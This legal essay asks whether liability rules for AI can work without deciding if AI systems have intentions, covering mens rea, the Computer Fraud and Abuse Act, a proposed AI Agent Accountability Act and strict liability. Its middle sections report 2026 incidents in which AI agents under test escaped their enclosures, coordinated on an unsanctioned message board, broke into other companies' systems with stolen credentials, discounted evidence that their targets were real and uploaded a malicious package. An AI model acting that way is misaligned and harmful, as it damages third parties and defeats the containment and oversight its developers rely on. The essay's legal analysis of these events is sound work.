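# Regulating AI behavior without deciding whether AI systems have intentions

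## What intention does in law, and what is disputed about AI

Many legal rules make a person's liability depend on what that person intended or knew. A man who leaves a restaurant with someone else's coat is a thief if he knew it wasn't his, but only careless if he mistook it for his own. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for human beings and later extended them to companies. AI systems now place orders, write to customers and run software with little supervision. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether these systems intend or know anything.

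Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They warn that the use of such programs might escape liability wherever liability depends on intention, and they propose objective standards of conduct instead. Other candidates are strict liability and the laws on products, animals and companies. A judge could apply many of these rules without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

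To intend a result, in the ordinary sense, is to act in order to bring it about. Many legal definitions also count acting while knowing that the result is practically certain.

### Why courts ask about states of mind

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay sort the uses of intention in American law by function. In contract law, intention separates a binding promise from a joke or social talk. Their leading example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a landowner signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious.

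In criminal law, whether a person deserves punishment, and how much, depends on what they intended. Joseph Morissette took spent bomb casings from a government practice range and said he thought the government had abandoned them. In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether Morissette meant to steal.

In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, a person who harms someone intentionally faces wider liability, has fewer defences, and may owe punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish. A person can be liable for an intentional wrong without wanting the harm. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a small boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell. Washington's supreme court held that he could be liable for an intentional wrong if he knew with substantial certainty that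 she would try to sit where the chair had been. Copyright law makes a similar distinction. A copier can be liable without intending to infringe, but willful infringement brings statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, as Ayres and Balkin note.

Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never simply described inner mental states. Their best evidence is that courts convict companies, which have no minds, by counting an employee's state of mind as the company's own. Zehmer's case also supports the conclusion, because he lost whether or not he was really joking. Morissette's case fits less well, because he would go free if jurors believed that he really thought the casings were abandoned. Jurors have to infer that belief from the circumstances, but they are still deciding what he believed.

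### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The best-known American scheme for it is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. The Code defines four terms to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through these provisions. New Hampshire's criminal code contains the same four levels in its *General Requirements of Culpability*.

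For example, a statute might prohibit destroying other people's records, and a technician might type a command that wipes a disk holding a clinic's only copy of its appointment records.

- She acts purposely if destroying the records is her "conscious object". Perhaps the clinic fired her friend and she wants revenge.
- She acts knowingly if she is aware that the loss is practically certain. She only wants to free the disk for another job, but she knows what is on it.
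- She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. She has read a note that the disk may hold live records, and she goes ahead because checking would take an hour.
- She acts negligently if she should be aware of such a risk and her failure to notice it departs grossly from a reasonable person's care. It never crosses her mind that the disk might be in use, though any competent technician would have looked.

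The command and the loss are the same in each case, but the blame decreases from the first to the last. A higher level of culpability always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so the negligent technician would not be guilty. The Code also allows liability without any mental element for minor offences it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability.

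If an AI agent (a model connected to software tools, which works through a task in steps) types the command while tidying up a server, the records are just as lost. But the first three definitions depend on a conscious object, awareness and conscious disregard, and people dispute whether the agent has any of these. Even for negligence, which concerns what the actor should have noticed, the Code measures the failure against "the circumstances known to him". A further obstacle is that the Code defines an act as a bodily movement, and the agent has no body.

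### Do AI systems intend anything?

Intention differs from consciousness, which is the capacity to have experiences, and from moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby feels pain and matters morally long before it can plan anything. Courts treat companies as having intentions, though nobody thinks companies feel anything. Intention also differs from responsibility, since a six-year-old can break a window on purpose without committing a crime. So a finding that an AI system intended some result would not show that it suffers, that anyone owes it anything, or that it deserves blame.

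Some writers hold that AI systems have no intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from the philosophical concept of intentionality, the property of being about something. Intentions have this property, but so do beliefs and perceptions. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, which Keshet calls derived intentionality. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. A person who sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog" has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to that person.

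Keshet then argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are like the thermometer. Such a model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and a sampling procedure picks one. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ, but Keshet sees this as randomness rather than choice, because no part of the process takes up an option as its own or could later disown it. Keshet applies the same argument to models that write out chains of reasoning before they answer, on the grounds that the reasoning steps are more output of the same kind. Without commitment, Keshet concludes, the models have no moral responsibility, and it stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

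Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless, although people can still learn true things from them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It adds that even a theory on which a model's words are about the world leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally.

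I would not rely only on Keshet's argument to support the no-intentions view, because it is about moral responsibility, which is a demanding standard.

A dog that digs under a fence to reach a bone seems to intend to get through, though it makes no commitments it could later answer for. So someone could accept Keshet's conclusion and still think an AI system intends things in a thinner sense, which may be all a given statute requires. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, because it describes models that learn only to predict existing text, with no sampling during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a second phase, in which people or other AI systems rate a model's responses and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones.

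A second view is that AI systems have intentions in a functional sense, meaning that describing them by their goals predicts what they do. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes several ways to predict an object's behavior. From the physical stance, one works from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how anyone can tell, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it can see that doing so loses a rook.

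Dennett considers the objection that his view makes everything an agent. A lectern, for example, could count as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. He replies that attributing these beliefs to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because everyone already knew that it would not move. Attributing beliefs and goals to the AI agent on the clinic's server helps a great deal. Someone who knows that the agent has instructions to free up space, and that it has read in a file that the disk is obsolete, can predict that it will try to wipe the disk and will look for another way if the first command fails. Nobody could work that out in practice from the billions of numbers inside the model.

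Gervais and Nay tested this kind of persistence. They asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system and, across fifty trials, disrupted its work with missing software, denied permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It switched methods, sometimes even programming languages, and it never swapped its goal for a different one, even when it gave up. Gervais and Nay say that its conduct has the structure from which courts usually infer purpose, and they would let courts treat such conduct as intentional for particular legal ends. They do not infer that the agent desired anything. The result covers one kind of task with a goal the experimenters supplied, and Keshet could accept all of it.

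*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says the intentional stance is often helpful for language models, but warns that the beliefs it assigns to them are much less stable than those of humans or animals. They change easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. This makes the stance awkward to use in court, where a judge or jury would want to know what the system "believed" at a particular moment.

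Dennett's position was stronger than "merely functional". In *True Believers* he argues that any system whose behavior the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a more cautious passage, in which Dennett says that some computers are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts. Lawyers who speak of functional intention usually need only this weaker claim.

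The third view is that some AI systems have intentions in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the most direct argument for it in *Going Whole Hog*. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT answers that it is Paris. They argue that answering a question is a speech act and therefore an action, and that anything that acts has intentions, which give its actions their goal. So ChatGPT has intentions. They offer each step as strong evidence that other evidence could in principle defeat. They deny being functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They also leave out consciousness, as researchers on animal minds often do.

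Cappelen and Dever answer the complaint that a language model is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton but is still valuable. A more careful skeptic would say that text prediction explains everything the model does, so there is no need to attribute intentions to it. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this for language models, or shown the equivalent for human brains.

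The first step of the argument is the easiest to challenge. Keshet would deny that the model "answers" in the sense that makes answering an action. Cappelen and Dever rely on hundreds of millions of users, who find it obvious that ChatGPT understands and answers them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the same judgments as a human habit that carries risks. Because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, a more impressive chatbot is unlikely to resolve the dispute.

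*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, based on existing theories of belief and desire. On some of these theories, believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, and on others it means behaving in ways that the belief best explains. The paper concludes that every viable theory of these kinds predicts that language agents, meaning AI agents built on language models, have beliefs and desires. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, a theorist can add a condition, for example that attributing beliefs to a system must explain its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

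Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether the models have intentions. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could then use the model's internal activity alone to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a model could represent the board without wanting to win. The better evidence for intentions comes from coding agents, which write a plan, follow it, and revise it when a test fails.

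They also raise several doubts. A user supplies the agent's goal, the agent starts each session from a blank slate, and its training leaves a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order among them. The first doubt seems weak for legal purposes, since employees also get their goals from someone else and still intend to carry them out. The second depends on the product, because an operator can give an agent a stored memory. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce very different behavior. Each session may be a separate agent with its own aims, or one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may underlie them all. If each session is a separate agent, a court would be asking about the intentions of an agent that may have existed for only twenty minutes.

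### Applying a rule twice

Lawmakers can examine a rule without deciding whether AI systems have intentions. They can assume first that the system has no intentions, then that it has them, and ask each time who is liable, what the claimant or prosecutor must prove, which defences are available, and whether the reason for the rule still holds. The functional view can fit either assumption, depending on whether "intention" in the rule means a pattern of conduct or something more.

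A rule is neutral if a court can apply it without deciding whether the system has mental states. It is stable if its result and justification stay the same whether or not the system has them. A rule can be neutral without being stable, as a contract case shows.

A bakery chain's AI purchasing agent agrees with a flour mill's sales software to buy forty tonnes of flour, and no human reads the terms. In the United States, the governing statute is usually the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* confirms that the Act applies to AI agents that buy for someone.

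If the purchasing agent has no intentions, the chain still owes the price. The mill must prove that the chain deployed the agent and that the two programs reached these terms. The chain can raise an ordinary contract defence such as fraud, but it cannot plead that none of its staff saw the order. The Act's drafters reasoned that whoever employs a program is responsible for the results, because a program is a tool with no volition of its own.

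Suppose the agent did intend to buy the flour. The chain would still owe the price, on the same proof, because the rule's wording does not depend on the agent's intention. But the drafters' reason for the rule would no longer apply, because they relied on the agent having no volition. They partly anticipated this, writing that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts might then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit.

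The loss matters in a harder case. Say the chain had told its agent to buy ten tonnes, and the agent bought forty because it forecast a shortage. If the agent is a faulty tool, its owner pays. If it has a will of its own, the chain's lawyers can argue, as employers do about human agents, that it exceeded its authority. A different reason for the rule would hold in both cases. The chain chose to let the program deal in its name and profits when the deals go well, and the mill had no way of seeing the ten-tonne limit. On that reasoning, the order for forty tonnes binds the chain.

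## When a law requires intention: the 2026 AI break-ins and US hacking law

A prosecutor who charges someone with computer hacking under the main US federal statute must prove intention, whereas the flour mill could collect its price without proving anything about anyone's state of mind. This requirement became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that several companies were testing broke into other organizations' computers without any human telling them to.

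### The break-ins

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked part of its production systems. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the agents were its own. It had been testing many copies of advanced models at a time, and they had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. This chronology comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which also cites figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the attack. METR counted more than 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where they planned the attack in over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried it out. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that OpenAI's system got in with stolen credentials and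 was looking for information it needed for a task.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. According to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and hacked another company, and it also blamed a misconfiguration. Tucker recounts a similar disclosure by Google.

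Anthropic judged its models' behavior misaligned, meaning at odds with what the company wants from them. It wrote that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Discounting such evidence comes close to recklessness under the Model Penal Code, which requires conscious disregard of a risk. But Anthropic was judging whether its models behave as they should, and it can do that from the record of what they read and did. The models went ahead despite signs in the text that the target was real, whether or not they were conscious of a risk, so Anthropic's finding doesn't show that they were reckless in the Code's sense.

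OpenAI instead called its models' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented", which describes the company's state of mind, not the agents'. Those words also help its defence, since a company can hardly have intended something it did not expect.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and it is still the main federal law against hacking. The offence closest to the Hugging Face attack, in subsection (a)(2), is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers practically every machine on the internet.

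Most of these elements concern observable facts. The server's logs can show whether somebody entered and what they took. Authorization depends on what the computer's owner allowed, so someone who gets in with a stolen password is still unauthorized. The alternative, exceeding authorized access, covers, for example, an employee who may use the company's network but opens a payroll folder that is off limits to her. A prosecutor would not need that alternative here, because OpenAI's agents had no permission to use Hugging Face's production systems at all.

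The mental element makes the case difficult. The Act uses "knowingly" in some offences and "intentionally" in others. For subsection (a)(2), Congress replaced an earlier "knowingly" with "intentionally", partly to spare people who stumble into someone else's files. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a further rule from the Justice Department's manual for its prosecutors. A prosecutor who has to show knowledge or intention must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of access, the facts that made the access unauthorized. A contractor who logs in before reading the email that cancelled his contract has no authorization, but he doesn't know the fact that took it away. The rule is department policy, so it doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs, but the department brings the federal criminal cases.

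The Act's provisions on damage also require intention. Two of them apply only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, although one then requires only recklessness about the damage and the other requires no fault about it at all. A third covers people who knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause damage by it, which is even harder to prove against a company that was running a test.

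*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows what difference this makes when a program does more than its maker planned. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. He expected it to spread quietly, but it multiplied so fast that computers crashed. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access, and under the Act as it then stood the government did not have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI's program also did more than its makers planned. Unlike Morris, however, OpenAI had put its agents in an enclosure to keep them out of other people's computers.

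Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so they must prove the same intention. The Act rules out claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would have trouble using it to argue that OpenAI built a poor enclosure. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" for these incidents.

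None of this protects a person who sends an agent to commit a crime. An extortionist who tells an agent to break into a hospital's billing system has the intention, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has one too. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a June 2026 executive order directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases against bad actors who use AI agents. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, the 2026 break-ins fall outside the bureau's focus, because by all public accounts nobody at the companies wanted them.

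### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they took any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI in July and August and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

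This seems right as a description of the conduct, and Johnson also writes that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges under the Act. But the substitution adds assumptions. An employee is a person whom a prosecutor can charge, and readers assume that an employee who uses a stolen password knows it isn't hers. That inference is so safe for a human that readers make it without noticing. For an AI agent, Keshet would dispute the inference and Cappelen and Dever would accept it, so the substitution cannot decide between them.

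An employee's intention can also count as her employer's, but Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that an AI agent's intention can count as a company's. He told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies were trying to break into anything. Even if an agent was doing so intentionally, he added, it would be pretty hard to attribute that to the companies, so he sees no clear way to make a case against them.

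Ohm's method gives a different result for the Anthropic incidents. Suppose that an Anthropic employee, in Claude's place, was told by her employer that a network was a simulation and assigned to attack it, and she broke into a real company. Her lawyer would compare her to Joseph Morissette, who said he thought the bomb casings were abandoned, and would argue that she didn't know the fact that made her access unauthorized. The prosecutor would point to the evidence she discounted. That might persuade a jury that she was reckless about whether the network was real, but recklessness isn't enough under the Justice Department's rule. So a human in Claude's position might well go free. Even if AI agents have beliefs and intentions, they may not have had the ones the Act requires.

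### Do repeated incidents supply knowledge?

Some lawyers would look for the mental element in the companies instead. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might act that way. In his view, a company that lets it happen after a second or later incident is at least acting knowingly. By late September, companies could have known of several incidents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news article on the hearing, reports that Hawley mentioned recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, as well as private companies and universities.

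Kajunju's argument shows that a company knew what its agents were capable of, but the Act is about a particular access to a particular computer. A company that runs a hundred tests may know that agents sometimes escape without knowing which test will go wrong or whose servers the agents will reach. Knowing about occasional escapes is well short of the practical certainty that could count as intention. The argument would be much stronger against a company that restarted a failed test without fixing the hole in the enclosure. Kajunju accepts that applying the Act to these incidents could be complicated.

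Past incidents are better evidence of recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its testing in a September 9 letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents*. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor candidate, though, because a prosecutor using its provision on reckless damage would first have to prove that the company intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

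### Applying the Act twice

Suppose that OpenAI's agents intended nothing. Software then caused the break-in, as a faulty controller might cause a lift accident, and the prosecutor has to show that a person had the required intention. The engineers intended to run a test, and no public account suggests that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or was practically certain that they would. On those accounts, nobody committed the offence, because nobody had the intention it requires.

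Now suppose the agents did intend to break in, in the fullest sense of the word. They knew the credentials were stolen and used them to get in. The intention the Act requires would then exist, but the agents could not be defendants. The Act's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other entities, and American courts do not treat software as any of these. The engineers would still not be guilty, because they intended only to run a test.

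The outcome and the reason for it are the same both times. Congress reserved these punishments for people who mean to break in, which protects the engineers equally well whether or not their agents had minds. A court can also reach this result without deciding what the agents intended, because the agents are not on trial. In the terms of the previous section, the Act is both neutral and stable here. But the stable outcome leaves Hugging Face with nobody to hold responsible under the Act, so a rule can pass both tests and still be a bad rule for the case.

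Proof that AI agents have intentions would therefore not give the prosecutor a defendant. It would matter only if courts treated an agent's intention as the company's own, and Raj doubts that step.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, the day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that the senators had introduced the bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they announced it, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes plans to introduce it. The bill had not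 become law by early December 2026. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, is a separate bill that mainly concerns agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill leaves open who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

According to 葉, a developer would be liable under the Hawley–Murphy bill if it both failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Neither condition depends on what the agent wanted, and the developer need not have wanted or expected the particular break-in. Because the bill covers developers that "should have known", a developer also could not use the excuse that it never checked.

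Accounts of the rule for operators differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for AI firms that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly. That recklessness is human, and a jury can assess it as it would a driver's. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, so the recklessness appears to be the agent's. If "recklessly" had its usual criminal meaning there, a court would have to address the dispute about AI minds by deciding whether an AI agent can consciously disregard a risk.

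A smaller case shows what liability for reckless deployment would add. A sales manager tells an agent to get a rival's unpublished price list by Friday, "whatever it takes", and goes home. The agent guesses a password on the rival's server and copies the list. Under the present Act, the manager is guilty if he meant the agent to break in. If he knew that the list was behind a login and that there was no lawful way to get it, a jury could easily conclude that he did. But if he only hoped the agent would find a copy posted by a customer, and realized that it might break in instead, he is not guilty, because he took a risk without intending a break-in. A rule against reckless deployment could make him liable, and the question at trial would be what he knew about the agent when he gave the instruction.

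If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would have to answer as both developer and operator, because it trained the agents and ran the test. The prosecutor would begin with what people at OpenAI knew about the models' ability to hack. That knowledge would be even easier to show against Anthropic, whose models were taking cybersecurity tests at the time. Most of the trial would then be about the enclosure. Witnesses would explain how the company had cut it off from the internet and whether anyone was watching the agents' messages. An unsanctioned message board carrying tens of thousands of messages would weaken the defence, as would a misconfiguration that an ordinary check would have caught.

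Under the bill, the developer would be liable for releasing a dangerous program with poor precautions whether or not the agents intended the break-in, because the evidence concerns what the developer knew and what safeguards it used. Holding the company liable is also justified either way, because it chose to build something that could break into computers and was in the best position to contain it. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti made this point to Tucker using the analogy of a tiger in an unlocked cage. The bill would therefore move the mental element from the moment of the break-in, when no human was involved, to the earlier moments when humans designed the agent, tested it and let it run.

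Whether it would fully succeed depends on how it defines hacking. If an agent "hacks" only when it commits an offence under the existing Act, the prosecutor must still prove intentional access, and only the agent could have intended it. The developer's lawyers would then call an expert witness such as Keshet. The drafters can avoid this by defining the agent's part as access that the computer's owner did not authorize, and using terms such as "intentionally" only for the humans. They would still have to address the argument that the agent's own choice breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. That argument belongs with the defences to strict liability.

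### Objections to the bill

One objection to the bill is that it would be too harsh. Murphy has said that executives could face prison, and "should have known" is a negligence standard. The Model Penal Code makes recklessness its default because its drafters thought that carelessness alone should rarely make someone a criminal. Imprisoning an engineer for a hole in a test environment that she failed to notice would conflict with that principle. But this objection applies mainly to the criminal penalty, so Congress could keep "should have known" for lawsuits and require proof of recklessness before anyone goes to prison.

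Patel raised a different worry at the September hearing, before the senators had announced their bill. He said the government cannot punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. The problem is most acute for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and whose safety restrictions users can remove. The developer of such a model knows that it can write attack code and that some users will remove the safeguards. The developer's liability would depend on whether a court thought reasonable safeguards had to survive deliberate removal. Requiring that would come close to banning capable open-weight models, but without it the victims of altered models would be left to pursue whoever altered them. Leaving victims to pursue that person seems fairer to me when the criminal can be found, because there is then a human with the required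 intention, and the present Act already covers him.

Bailey has doubts about amending the Act at all, because hacking laws are meant to be technology neutral. If two companies' security scanners accidentally entered a stranger's network and copied the same files, one following a fixed script and the other using a language model, a statute about AI agents would impose the new liability only on the second company. One reason to treat them differently is that an agent can find ways out that nobody programmed, so its developer has to guard against more. But a rule for any program that selects its own targets would address that difference better than a rule for AI.

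The bill could also affect what companies are willing to write down. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies' own reports, and no law obliges AI companies to report when their leading models are hacked or misused, as Ohm told the senators. If calling a model "reckless" in a report can help convict the company, its lawyers will prefer the word "unexpected". They may also be uneasy about tests of hacking ability, since the results are proof of what the company knew. A "should have known" standard reduces the advantage of not testing, but it doesn't address vague reports. Congress would need to require companies to disclose incidents to do that.

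Most of the Republicans at the hearing worried more broadly that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both made this argument, and President Trump has generally taken the same position. Their concern is the burden of liability in general, so it would apply equally to a rule that didn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reports. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed exempting AI laboratories from liability.

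Ohm's proposals rely less on criminal law. He told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He pointed to state tort law and to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices. According to LaCasse, he also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. For attacks that kill or seriously injure someone, he would impose strict liability, so that a patient hurt when an agent shut down a hospital's systems would not have to prove what anyone knew.

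## Strict liability, and whether an AI system's own choice can be a defence

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of intention or carelessness. If Congress adopted Ohm's proposal, the hospital patient would have to prove that the company's agent shut down the systems and that the shutdown caused her injury, but not what the agent wanted. The dispute about AI minds could still matter to causation, because courts sometimes excuse a defendant when someone else freely chose to do the harm, and the company could argue that its agent made such a choice.

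### From a flooded mine to abnormally dangerous activities

The classic case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay. Justice Blackburn, whose reasoning the Lords approved, wrote that a person who keeps something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land must be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean unusual and especially dangerous.

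An AI agent that gets out of a testing enclosure fits Blackburn's words well, but English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1947 the Lords rejected the claim of a munitions inspector hurt by an explosion inside a factory, because nothing had escaped from it. Since 1994 a claimant has also had to show damage of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. In 2003 the Lords confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so Ohm's patient could not use it.

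American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American Law Institute summary of the law that judges often follow, limits the rule to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The rule covers injuries to people and damage to physical property, so a company whose data an AI agent copied probably couldn't recover damages under it.

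Whether AI meets the conditions for strict liability depends partly on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is about as common as driving, but only a few companies train models that can break into computers, or run hundreds of copies of such a model in a test.

The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance and handling would have prevented the leak. Anthropic and Meta both blamed a misconfiguration for their models' break-ins, and a judge who followed Posner could find that ordinary care would have prevented the break-ins too. The claimant would reply that misconfigurations keep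 happening at well-funded companies, and that it is hard to predict what a capable agent will do with one. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for US states. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier AI models an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be liable only for catastrophic harm, such as a hundred deaths within twelve months, more than a billion dollars of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face. It might help Ohm's patient, but only if the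 shutdown of her hospital counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Why careful operators may still do too much

Negligence law already makes companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why that may not be enough. Courts can judge how carefully someone drives, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Careful drivers therefore pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, and have no reason to consider them when deciding how much to drive, which Shavell called their level of activity.

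Suppose an operator is deciding whether to let an AI agent work unattended overnight. The run is worth $10,000 to the operator. Without precautions, there is a 3% chance that the agent will cause strangers a loss of $1.5 million, which is an expected loss of $45,000. Monitoring the agent costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected loss to $15,000. Because monitoring costs much less than the $30,000 it saves, a court would call it reasonable care.

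| | Run without monitoring | Run with monitoring | No run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's expected gain under negligence | −35 | +8 | 0 |
| Operator's expected gain under strict liability | −35 | −7 | 0 |
| Society's expected gain | −35 | −7 | 0 |

Under negligence, the operator monitors the agent and runs it. She gains 8, the strangers bear an expected loss of 15, and society is worse off by 7. Under strict liability, she bears that loss herself, so she does not run the agent. If the run were worth 20 instead of 10, she would run the agent under either rule, and society would gain 3. Strict liability therefore stops only the runs that cost more than they are worth, provided the operator can estimate the risk and pay for the damage.

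In theory, a negligence court could reach the same result by holding that a reasonable operator would not have run the agent at all. But the judge would need to know what the run was worth, and usually only the operator knows that. Strict liability leaves the operator to decide whether the run is worth the risk.

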